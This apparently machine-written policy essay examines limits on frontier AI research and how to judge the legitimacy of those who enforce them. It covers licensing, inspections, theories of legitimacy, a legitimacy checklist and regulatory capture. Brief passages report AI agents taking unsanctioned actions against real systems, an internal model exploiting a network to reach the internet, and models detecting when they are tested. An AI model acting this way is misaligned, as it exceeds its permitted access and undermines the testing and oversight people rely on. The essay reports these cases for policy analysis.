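# Limits on AI research and the legitimacy of those who enforce them

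## Limits on AI research and the bodies that could enforce them

A research limit is a rule that forbids, delays or attaches conditions to work on artificial intelligence. It may apply to an experiment, the training of a new model, the publication of a method or the sharing of a finished system. Legislators, companies and campaigners propose such limits mostly because they fear that more capable systems could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or could escape human control. Every limit needs an enforcer, a body that decides what the rule covers and penalizes those who break it.

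Suppose a country bans experiments in which an AI system improves its own training methods, unless the enforcer gives permission, and two laboratories ask to run the same experiment. If the enforcer is a body that both laboratories trust, its engineers check the two plans against public criteria, refuse both, and explain why. Now suppose the enforcer is an official who refuses one laboratory because its founder criticised the official in the press, and gives the other a permit because its founder is a friend. Under the same ban, the dangerous experiment now goes ahead at the friend's laboratory, and the critic cannot pursue that research.

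An enforcer's legitimacy (roughly, its claim to be obeyed) may not settle whether a limit reduces danger or becomes a tool for incumbents, officials or rulers. An official who refuses every applicant out of spite still stops a dangerous experiment, and a body that everybody trusts can misread a plan and approve work that ends in disaster. Much depends on what the limit restricts and what powers the enforcer holds.

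### Frontier models and what goes into them

Most proposed limits concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A statute needs a more precise definition. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the act, also known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one that produces general output, adapts to a wide range of tasks, and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train on a broad data set. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The number of operations is a rough proxy for capability. The legislative findings in *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day also pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

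The three main inputs to AI progress are computing power (or "compute"), data, and algorithms, the methods by which a model learns from the data. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, asks how states could police an international halt to the most advanced AI. Scher points out that if a government controlled only compute, progress would continue through data and algorithms. Anyone who wants a lasting halt will therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware. Research is harder to police because algorithms are ideas, while compute takes the form of chips and buildings that an inspector can often find.

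### What a limit can touch

Rules can apply as early as the experiment. According to press reports described in Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Rules can also apply to the training run, the long and costly computation that turns algorithms and data into a new model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require firms to submit plans to a new federal department before development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

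Scher gives two older precedents from American law for limits on publication. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, a doctrine called "born secret". The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid the publication of patent applications that bear on national security.

A limit on release governs whether and how a developer lets outsiders use a model. The developer may offer the model as an online service or publish its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can then run. Export controls govern foreigners' access by requiring a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge reach them. These controls already cover some software. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list.

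None of these limits has to be a ban. Scher separates banned research from "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and much of the practical argument is about which work belongs in each category.

### Research and products

Rules on experiments, training runs and publication restrict research, while rules on release restrict products. Export controls can restrict either: a company may need a licence to sell finished software abroad, and a researcher may need one to explain an unpublished technique to a foreign colleague.

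Limits on AI research and limits on release have very different effects, but people often conflate them, partly because some bills combine them. The Sanders–Casar proposal, for example, would both pause advanced development and require approval before public deployment. A rule on release alone lets a company build, study and internally use any model it likes, as long as it does not offer the model to the public. A research limit may prevent both the model and the knowledge that building it would have produced.

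The argument for limiting AI research as well as released products is that harm can occur before release. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen events during ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recounts that in September 2026 an internal model at OpenAI exploited a badly configured network and gained limited access to the internet, after which the company paused some training. A rule on release would not have covered that model, because OpenAI had not released it.

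Existing law still mostly regulates products. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Prohibitions there address the uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because companies build the models elsewhere.

California's law falls between regulating products and regulating research. It requires a public report on each released model, but large developers must also publish a safety framework. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, that framework must address the security of unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its frontier models. The law therefore covers some activity inside the laboratory, though it doesn't require anyone to get permission for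 an experiment.

### Enforcers and their tools

Six kinds of body could enforce a limit. They differ in whom they answer to as much as in what they can do.

| Enforcer | Whom it answers to | Usual tools |
|---|---|---|
| Executive department | The head of government | Licences, inspections, secrecy orders, funding conditions, referral for criminal prosecution |
| Independent agency | The legislature and courts; the head of government cannot dismiss its leaders at will | Licences, inspections, fines |
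| Standards body | A parent ministry or its own members | Tests and published standards, with few penalties or none |
| Private auditors | The companies that pay them, or a regulator that accredits them | Access to records, audit reports |
| Companies among themselves | Their boards, and one another | Internal controls, joint pledges, voluntary pauses |
| International body | Its member states | Declarations and inspections; member states do the punishing |

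A licence puts the burden on the researcher, who must wait for the enforcer's approval, so delay alone can do damage. Inspections shift the work to the enforcer, which needs skilled people on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A secrecy order stops the researcher from disclosing the work and also keeps outsiders from seeing the material they would need to judge whether the order made sense. Funding conditions constrain only those who need the money, so they affect universities far more than the richest AI companies.

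Criminal penalties work largely through fear. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to twenty years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime under an international agreement would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but admits that the figure is speculative. If it is roughly right, most of the reduction would come from people who stopped without being prosecuted. Some of them would presumably also drop lawful work that looked similar.

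The other enforcers have less leverage. The federal government's main testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a standards body, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish it in law. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues found abroad lacks the power to act on its own findings. Private auditors can look closely, but Lorica distrusts letting the firms they grade pay them, as credit rating agencies were paid before the financial crisis. International inspectors can have broad formal powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to inspect any facility in any member state at short notice, and the state may not refuse, but no member has ever requested such an inspection.

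### Why research takes more judgement to police

A finished model gives an inspector much more to examine than research does. The inspector can add up the operations used to train it, test it and compare the results with a threshold. The tests are not conclusive, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and Scher thinks a surprising score can only justify a closer look.

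Limits on AI research are hard to enforce partly because some research needs little compute. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a standard data-centre chip, or around 10²¹ operations in all, one hundred-thousandth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But researchers need far more compute to test whether an idea works in a large model, which makes them easier to detect at that stage.

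Deciding what an experiment means is harder. Whoever reviews a research plan has to predict where the work will lead, which Scher calls inherently difficult. Some of the most consequential innovations behave differently in small and large models, so reviewers may learn little about the danger from a modest result. Ben Lorica, a technology writer sceptical of new regulation, asks what a ban on self-improvement would forbid. Would it cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve part of the training process, or an agent that runs the experiments and picks the best result? An experiment's purpose can also be hard to judge. Researchers who want to know whether a model can break into computers need a realistic setting in which it can try, and from outside that may look much like training it to do so.

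An enforcer of research limits will therefore have a lot of discretion, meaning freedom to decide cases without a published standard, and an official could use it to settle scores. Outsiders can check whether an official applied a numerical limit, but when a rule depends on what an experiment might lead to, a spiteful refusal can look the same on paper as an honest one. The field is also small. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development, so an enforcer would often know the firms and individuals it dealt with by name. That would make monitoring easier, but it would also make it easier to act on grudges. Scher, who wants research restrictions to work, warns that without safeguards bad actors could use the enforcement system for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

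Legislators can leave enforcers less discretion by setting a crude limit, such as a cap on the compute that any experiment may use. But a cap low enough to catch the dangerous small experiments would also catch many harmless ones, and a higher cap would miss about half of the innovations in the study that Scher cites.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

Few of these limits are in force. Apart from the 2026 orders against the developer Anthropic, the US federal government relies mostly on promises. The main one is a September accord on internal controls and outside audits, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

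The states have gone further, though mainly by requiring companies to disclose information. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California places the most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must explain how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the bill prescribes no particular standard for doing so, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). New York's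 law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This rulemaking power could give the office real discretion.

Binding duties are rare in other countries too. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law, and that of these jurisdictions only the European Union requires developers to evaluate their models.

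Proposals in Congress range from disclosure rules to bans on research. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Sanders–Casar and Khanna proposals would ban lines of research outright. In September, Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass. Lorica, writing just before the November elections, doubted that proposals of this kind would become law soon but thought some might become litmus tests in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary.

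## What makes an enforcer legitimate

People use the word "legitimate" for three properties of an enforcer. Legality means the enforcer acts within its powers under existing law. Justified authority means the enforcer has a good claim to people's obedience. Accepted authority means people believe they ought to obey, whether or not they are right. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call the last two the normative and sociological senses of the word. They point out that disputes over the World Trade Organization's legitimacy are usually about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many people think it does.

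Legality, justified authority and accepted authority can each occur without the other two. If an old emergency law lets a minister close any computing facility, and the minister uses it to close a critic's laboratory, the closure is legal, but the minister has no good claim to obedience and hardly anyone thinks otherwise. An engineer at a government testing office might see that a training run is about to go badly wrong and tell the laboratory to stop. The engineer has no legal power to give orders, and the staff think the engineer is an alarmist, but they would do well to obey, which on some accounts is enough for justified authority. A celebrated founder might tell a whole industry which experiments to avoid, and people might accept the founder's authority and feel bound to comply, even though no law backs the founder and the advice mostly protects the founder's own products.

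Some philosophers think a right to rule creates a duty to obey. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, think a state may be entitled to issue commands that citizens have no duty to follow. Buchanan and Keohane make the weaker claim that legitimacy gives people "content-independent" reasons to comply with a rule, or at least not to interfere with it, whatever they think of that particular rule. A research limit needs reasons like these, because a researcher who obeys only the refusals he agrees with is hardly limited by them.

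### Belief and consent

The German sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a matter of belief. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society* (1922), he argued that habit, self-interest and loyalty are too unreliable a basis for rule, so every system of authority also tries to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. People may hold that belief because they accept the legality of the rules and the offices created under them, revere a long tradition, or are devoted to an exceptional person. Weber acknowledged that many people obey without this belief, out of opportunism or because they have no acceptable alternative.

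The British political theorist Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, calls Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He objects that if legitimacy is simply belief, rulers can make themselves legitimate through good publicity, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. Beetham also gives the best reply on Weber's behalf, which is that people base such beliefs on how their rulers behave. He has some sympathy with this, but thinks a social scientist should then examine the rulers' behaviour directly instead of polling people about legitimacy.

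Beetham argues that power is legitimate to the extent that it conforms to established rules, that beliefs shared by the powerful and their subordinates can justify those rules, and that there is evidence of the subordinates' consent. Consent means public acts such as voting, signing a contract or swearing an oath, which count even when people perform them out of self-interest. An enforcer can fail the test of shared beliefs even if nobody's beliefs change. Beetham's example is the British electoral system, which he thought was losing legitimacy because its results had drifted away from the votes cast while society still believed in representation. An office that licenses AI research would lose legitimacy in the same way if its refusals gradually stopped matching the danger of the research, perhaps years before the public noticed.

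These conditions would allow a society that believes in persecution to have a legitimate persecutor. Beetham replies that he is explaining why people cooperate with power or resist it, and that he leaves the moral question to philosophers. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means his conditions cannot establish that an enforcer has justified authority.

### Expertise and the power to challenge

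The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a central test for when obedience is reasonable, the "normal justification thesis", which Hershovitz (2003) quotes in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*. Someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their orders than by working out what to do yourself. Raz adds two conditions, which Kirby calls the dependence and independence conditions in *The Service Conception*. The first is that orders should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The second is that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself.

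Expertise alone can satisfy the central test. In Hershovitz's example, Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine, so he does better by following Eboo, a doctor, than by choosing his own pills. Eboo's authority over Andy may not extend to Dave, who is also a doctor. Similarly, a government inspector may lack authority over a laboratory that knows more about the experiment it designed. But Hershovitz adds that even if Dave knows slightly more than Eboo, he should follow Eboo if emotional involvement in his own illness biases his judgment. A laboratory that expects to earn billions from an experiment may be similarly biased, and would then have reason to follow an inspector who knows slightly less.

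An authority can also be legitimate without special knowledge, by solving a coordination problem such as which side of the road to drive on. If several laboratories would each postpone a risky experiment provided the others did, an enforcer could help them all by announcing and enforcing a rule.

Expertise can't satisfy all of Raz's conditions, though. Even an official who understands machine learning well violates the dependence condition by refusing a permit over a grudge, because the grudge gives the laboratory no reason to stop.

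Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz's test supplies "reasons of the wrong kind". You might save more money by obeying a thrifty neighbour, but that doesn't give the neighbour a right to give you orders. Hershovitz concludes that the test fails for democracies, and Rondel argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) that it cannot explain their authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz discusses the related complaint that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one. The independence condition answers at least the case of the neighbour, since people have good reason to run their own finances even if they do it badly, but they have much less reason to decide for themselves about an experiment that could kill strangers.

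The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and nobody could stop it. He calls this domination, an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies the idea to AI governance and argues that an institution can dominate people even if it does only good. Pettit's remedy is to let people subject to a power challenge its decisions and get them changed.

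Critics of Pettit object that unused power does no harm, so a power should be judged by how likely it is to be abused. Pettit replies that people who depend on someone's goodwill begin to flatter and watch their words, even if that person never acts. For example, a laboratory that needs a permit next year has a strong reason to keep its founder from criticising the licensing office now.

### Mandate, results and process

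Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who studied the European Union, divided legitimacy into input and output. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that reflect what the governed want, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput", the quality of the decision-making process, including its openness and accountability. She thinks that strong input can compensate for weak output, and vice versa, but that good process can't replace either. She also thinks that a corrupt or secretive process damages both. A well-run office that licenses AI research may therefore still be enforcing a limit that nobody voted for and that makes nobody safer.

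Bodies above the state have a harder time with input, because nobody elects them. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that the consent of states is enough: a tyranny has no legitimacy of its own to pass on, and a weak democracy may join only because staying out would ruin it. They also reject global democracy as a requirement, since there is no global public that could practise it. Their own standard has several parts:

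- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights must go on consenting to the body.
- The body must not persist in serious injustice, must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would significantly exceed, and must act in line with its own declared procedures and goals.
- It must justify controversial policies in public, release the information that outsiders need to judge it, and let them contest whom it answers to and for what.

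They call the conditions on injustice, benefit and integrity "counting principles", meaning that a body has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them.

Buchanan and Keohane concede that openness can backfire, since negotiators may posture when the public is watching. They still defend a strong but rebuttable presumption in favour of transparency, because further discussion can correct the harms of too much openness, while the public has no democratic answer to secret acts by an unaccountable bureaucracy. This argument seems right for trade talks but is weaker for dangerous research, because discussion cannot undo the publication of instructions for making a weapon.

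### Four invented enforcers

A statute could let a security official stop a line of AI research and forbid the laboratory to tell anyone. The order would be legal, and many people might accept such a rule for weapons work, which would satisfy Beetham's condition about shared beliefs. It might also satisfy Raz's central test if the official knows of a danger that the laboratory has missed, but the laboratory cannot tell whether this is so. Kirby asks whether Raz tacitly needs a further condition, that subjects reliably believe the authority meets the test. A secret order without reasons would usually fail that condition. It would also fail Pettit's test unless a judge with access to the evidence could overturn it. The judge's review would not require publishing the dangerous details.

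**A skilled company with no public mandate.** Suppose one company owns most of the computing power that smaller laboratories rent, employs the best safety engineers in the field, and refuses to host experiments it considers too risky. Contract law allows this. Weber would hesitate to call it authority, since he distinguished a monopolist who dictates terms from a ruler whose commands people feel a duty to obey. Raz's test gives the company a real claim to authority over laboratories that know less, but that claim weakens wherever the company profits from a refusal, much as regulatory capture weakens an agency's claim. Smaller laboratories have no say in the rules and nowhere to appeal, so in Scharpf's terms the company may have excellent output legitimacy but almost no input legitimacy.

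**A popular censor.** Voters elect a censor who removes AI papers that frighten them, and four-fifths of the public approve. The censor easily passes Weber's test and has strong input legitimacy. Whether Beetham's conditions hold depends on who counts as subordinate, because the researchers may share none of the beliefs that support the office. If the censor cannot tell a dangerous paper from one that only has an alarming title, researchers would do better to use their own judgement, so the censor fails Raz's test. Popularity isn't enough to pass Pettit's test, because a majority's approval gives the censored minority no way to contest a decision.

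If twenty states sign a treaty that lets inspectors enter data centres and report forbidden training runs, those inspectors will be unelected and little known to voters. On Buchanan and Keohane's standard they can still be legitimate, provided that democratic members keep renewing their consent, the inspectors follow their own procedures, and outside scientists can check their methods. If a dictatorship hosts some of the data centres, the treaty needs that government's signature for inspectors to enter them, but under this standard the signature does not strengthen the inspectors' right to be there.

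The company and the censor are the most useful of these cases because each does very well on one measure and badly on others. The company has expert judgement, but smaller laboratories have no way to appeal its decisions. The censor has an electoral mandate but lacks the expertise to recognise danger.

### Scores for existing AI regimes

Tony Rost, director of the Superintelligence Governance Institute, tries to apply such theories systematically in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Rost rates six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six dimensions. The rating for legitimacy depends on whether an arrangement publicly justifies its decisions in terms that those subject to them could reasonably accept. The rating for non-domination, which follows Pettit, depends on whether affected people can effectively contest decisions.

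| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| Software that predicts reoffending, used in US sentencing | Strained | Strained |
| US Food and Drug Administration rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing |

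The company commitments include the promises developers made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and individual safety policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Rost fails these commitments on legitimacy because no democratic body authorised them, and because the companies define the risks, choose the tests, run them and interpret the results. Rost also fails them on non-domination because companies can revise them alone. Outside observers described Anthropic's May 2025 changes to its policy as a weakening, but nobody outside the company had the power to object or demand a justification. Rost gives companies some credit for correcting themselves, since several have delayed or restricted releases after their own tests.

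These ratings depend heavily on judgement. Rost designed the framework and is the only rater, and says that another analyst could reasonably reach different conclusions in borderline cases. Rost flags three ratings as borderline, none of them in the table above. But the companies' legitimacy score depends more on the framework than it seems to. Rost reserves "failing" for arrangements with no democratic authorisation that exercise something like governmental power, and for private decisions without accountability to the people affected. Once one accepts that description of the companies, the score follows almost automatically. An analyst who saw the commitments as a firm's rules for its own products might consider democratic authorisation irrelevant, or count lawsuits and departing customers as a weak form of challenge. Rost's ratings also predate the September accord, whose outside audits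 might improve the companies' accountability scores.

Another mismatch with research limits is that Rost is mostly concerned with the public's power over those who build and use AI, whereas such limits also put researchers under someone's power. Researchers need a way to contest the refusal of a permit, and the public needs a way to contest a permit granted recklessly.

More broadly, Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently than the capacity to correct or halt a system. Rost argues that this is because a regulator can shut a system down without understanding it, but people need some understanding of a decision to accept its justification or contest it. Rost also estimates that frontier models can detect tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, which can make it hard for even an honest enforcer to show that a refusal was right. Rost acknowledges that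 six cases cannot establish the pattern, because the arrangements that govern the most capable models also tend to have the weakest institutions.

### The working checklist

The accounts give eight questions to ask about any enforcer. One is about legality, one about accepted authority, and six about justified authority. No minimum score makes an enforcer legitimate. On Buchanan and Keohane's approach, an enforcer's claim to justified authority is stronger the better it does on more of those six, though persistent violations of basic rights can defeat the claim outright.

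1. **Legality:** Does existing law give the enforcer this power, and has the enforcer stayed within it?
2. **Mandate:** Did elected representatives, or the people whom the limit binds, have a real say in creating it?
3. **Competence:** Would researchers avoid more harm by following the enforcer than by relying on their own judgement or on a feasible alternative?
4. **Relevant reasons:** Does the enforcer decide according to danger, and treat critics and friends alike?
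5. **Openness:** Does the enforcer publish its reasons or, where publication would itself be dangerous, show them to an independent reviewer?
6. **Challenge:** Can researchers and the endangered public take a decision to someone who is independent of the enforcer and can overturn it in time?
7. **Revision:** Can outsiders get the limit, or the enforcer's own powers, changed or ended?
8. **Acceptance:** Do researchers, companies and the public believe they ought to obey, a belief that the psychologist Tom Tyler linked to fair procedures and to compliance?

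## Regulatory capture, political misuse and honest error

Suppose an office that licenses AI training runs exempts every model below a certain size, and someone then uses an exempt model to help build a weapon. A large developer may have lobbied for the exemption for a year because its next model was just under the size limit. The minister may have ordered the exemption as a favour to a donor. Or the office's engineers may have misjudged what small models could do.

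The developer's campaign would be regulatory capture, in which a rule or agency gradually comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The minister's favour is political misuse, in which officeholders use a limit to punish critics, reward allies or hold power. The engineers made an honest error. The public suffers the same harm in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Engineers who misjudged small models might need to talk to developers more, while a captured office probably talks to them too much already.

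### How an industry obtains a rule

The University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His article became the classic statement of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

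Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry could ask the state for cash, but new firms would enter to share the subsidy. A politically strong industry will therefore usually prefer to control who may enter. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries also want the state to restrict substitutes. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

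In return for such rules, the industry offers politicians what Stigler calls "votes and resources", which include campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. A politician who refuses can expect the industry to support an opponent. Voters who lose from the rule rarely stop it, because each loses too little to make it worth learning about. As ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a mass of consumers. Frontier AI fits this description well, since a handful of companies build the most capable models, and those models might endanger nearly everyone.

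Stigler also thought that politics limits what large firms can get, because small firms have more influence over a political decision than over a market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest American refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, generalised the theory in 1976. In his model, a politician wants support from consumers as well as producers. Raising a regulated price pleases the industry and annoys its customers, so the politician raises it only until a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. The price normally ends up between the competitive and monopoly levels, so the industry gains something but seldom everything it wants. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later added that a rule can improve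 health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators.

### Paid silence and shared outlook

Legislators usually know less about an industry than the agency they appoint to regulate it. In 1991, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model of regulatory capture based on this gap. In the model, a legislature relies on an agency to learn a firm's true costs. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence that the costs are low. It can hide this evidence but cannot forge it. If the agency stays silent, the legislature overpays the firm, and the firm can use part of the extra profit to reward the agency.

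The same reasoning applies to a testing office that finds a dangerous capability in a new model. Suppose a truthful report would cost the developer $10 million, and each dollar of benefit to the officials costs it two dollars because it has to disguise any reward, perhaps as a well-paid job two years later. The most it can profitably offer is then worth $5 million to them. A legislature could keep the office honest by making a truthful report worth more than that to the officials. It could also reduce the developer's gain from concealment, which would lower the most the developer could profitably offer. *Corporations and Regulators* (2013), which models collusion, similarly concludes that capture results when the company's benefit is high relative to the regulator's cost.

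Capture can also happen without payment. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "cultural capture" for officials' tendency to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, know socially or regard as having higher status. AI regulators are especially exposed to this because they recruit from the same small pool as the companies. *Both eyes open* (2023) warns that this overlap can lead to group-think about what the risks are.

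Officials also depend on the industry for facts. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that lawmakers must rely on industry expertise because the systems are complex. Companies can use this reliance to shape legal definitions so that the costs fall on someone else. But an agency that shuts the industry out may lose useful information. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai models an interest group that can shift a regulator's preferences, and finds that the prospect of such influence can lead the group to supply more information.

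### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too easily. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

- State what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for others to refute.
- Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

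Carpenter and Moss compare a typical accusation of regulatory capture to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim quarrelling with his son a few days earlier. The police should investigate the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone. The capture literature often cites an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to see things as the railways did. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted.

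Carpenter and Moss also reject Stigler's advice to infer the purpose of a rule from its effects. Almost any regulation moves money around, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust once they had complied with it, and inferred that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia or broad public support could equally explain why the standard survived.

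Their first requirement is hard to meet for AI research. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket measuring the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. But few statutes cover AI research, so the two sides in a dispute about capture may simply disagree about what the rules should achieve.

Proof of capture doesn't by itself justify scrapping a rule. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement, and "weak" when industry influence has reduced the benefits of a rule that still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is common.

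Carpenter and Moss admit that their definition, by requiring intent, will miss some real cases of capture. It would miss much cultural capture, since an official can absorb an industry's outlook without anyone at a company planning it. The definition treats such an official's mistake as an honest error, which seems too generous if the official keeps making the same error in the same companies' favour for ten years.

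### Political misuse and honest error

Stigler's theory is mostly about industries using the state, but he mentioned in passing that the state may single out an industry for "alien purposes". In political misuse, an officeholder with broad discretion wants something that the law doesn't authorise, such as a critic's silence, and looks for a permitted ground for an order that would achieve it. The officeholder cites only danger in the order. Other companies can guess the real reason and keep quiet, so one order may discipline a whole industry. Critics of the Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic allege retaliation of this kind.

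Misuse and capture can overlap. Stigler expected a party with a firm hold on office to solicit requests for protection and charge more for it. If a developer asks an official who owns shares in it to refuse permits to its rivals, and the official does so, the refusal is both misuse and capture.

Honest errors can be just as harmful as capture or misuse, and they are sometimes hard to foresee. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to model one company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this analysis, a badly designed minimum for spending on safety can make the product less safe overall, because the first company cuts its own effort and relies on what the law requires of the second. This happens without any lobbying or malice. Better-designed rules improved safety in the analysis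 and could leave both companies better off.

Readers can seldom tell from the text of a bad decision whether it resulted from regulatory capture, political misuse or honest error. Drafts, meeting records and the treatment of similar cases are more useful evidence, though each can mislead.

| Suspected failure | Evidence for it | How that evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | A change that departs from the rule's purpose follows pressure from companies that wanted it | Companies also ask for changes that are right on the merits |
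| Political misuse | The enforcer treats equally risky plans differently, according to who criticised or supported the officeholder | The critic's plan may really be riskier in a way outsiders cannot see |
| Honest error | Mistakes hurt friends and critics alike, and the enforcer corrects them when someone points them out | An honest official may defend a mistake out of pride, or lack the legal power to fix it |

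### Industry influence on AI policy

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They left out anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

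| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems, measures and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, and meet policymakers privately or at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who may then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release them selectively | 9 |
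| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and their coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting can be subtle. One interviewee compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Another thought that companies' voluntary safety policies effectively set the agenda for regulation. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies also use safety technology to exert legal influence.

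The interviews show what experts believed about companies' influence but can't establish its effects. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but there was much less agreement on the other goals, which makes it hard to say what a captured policy would be departing from.

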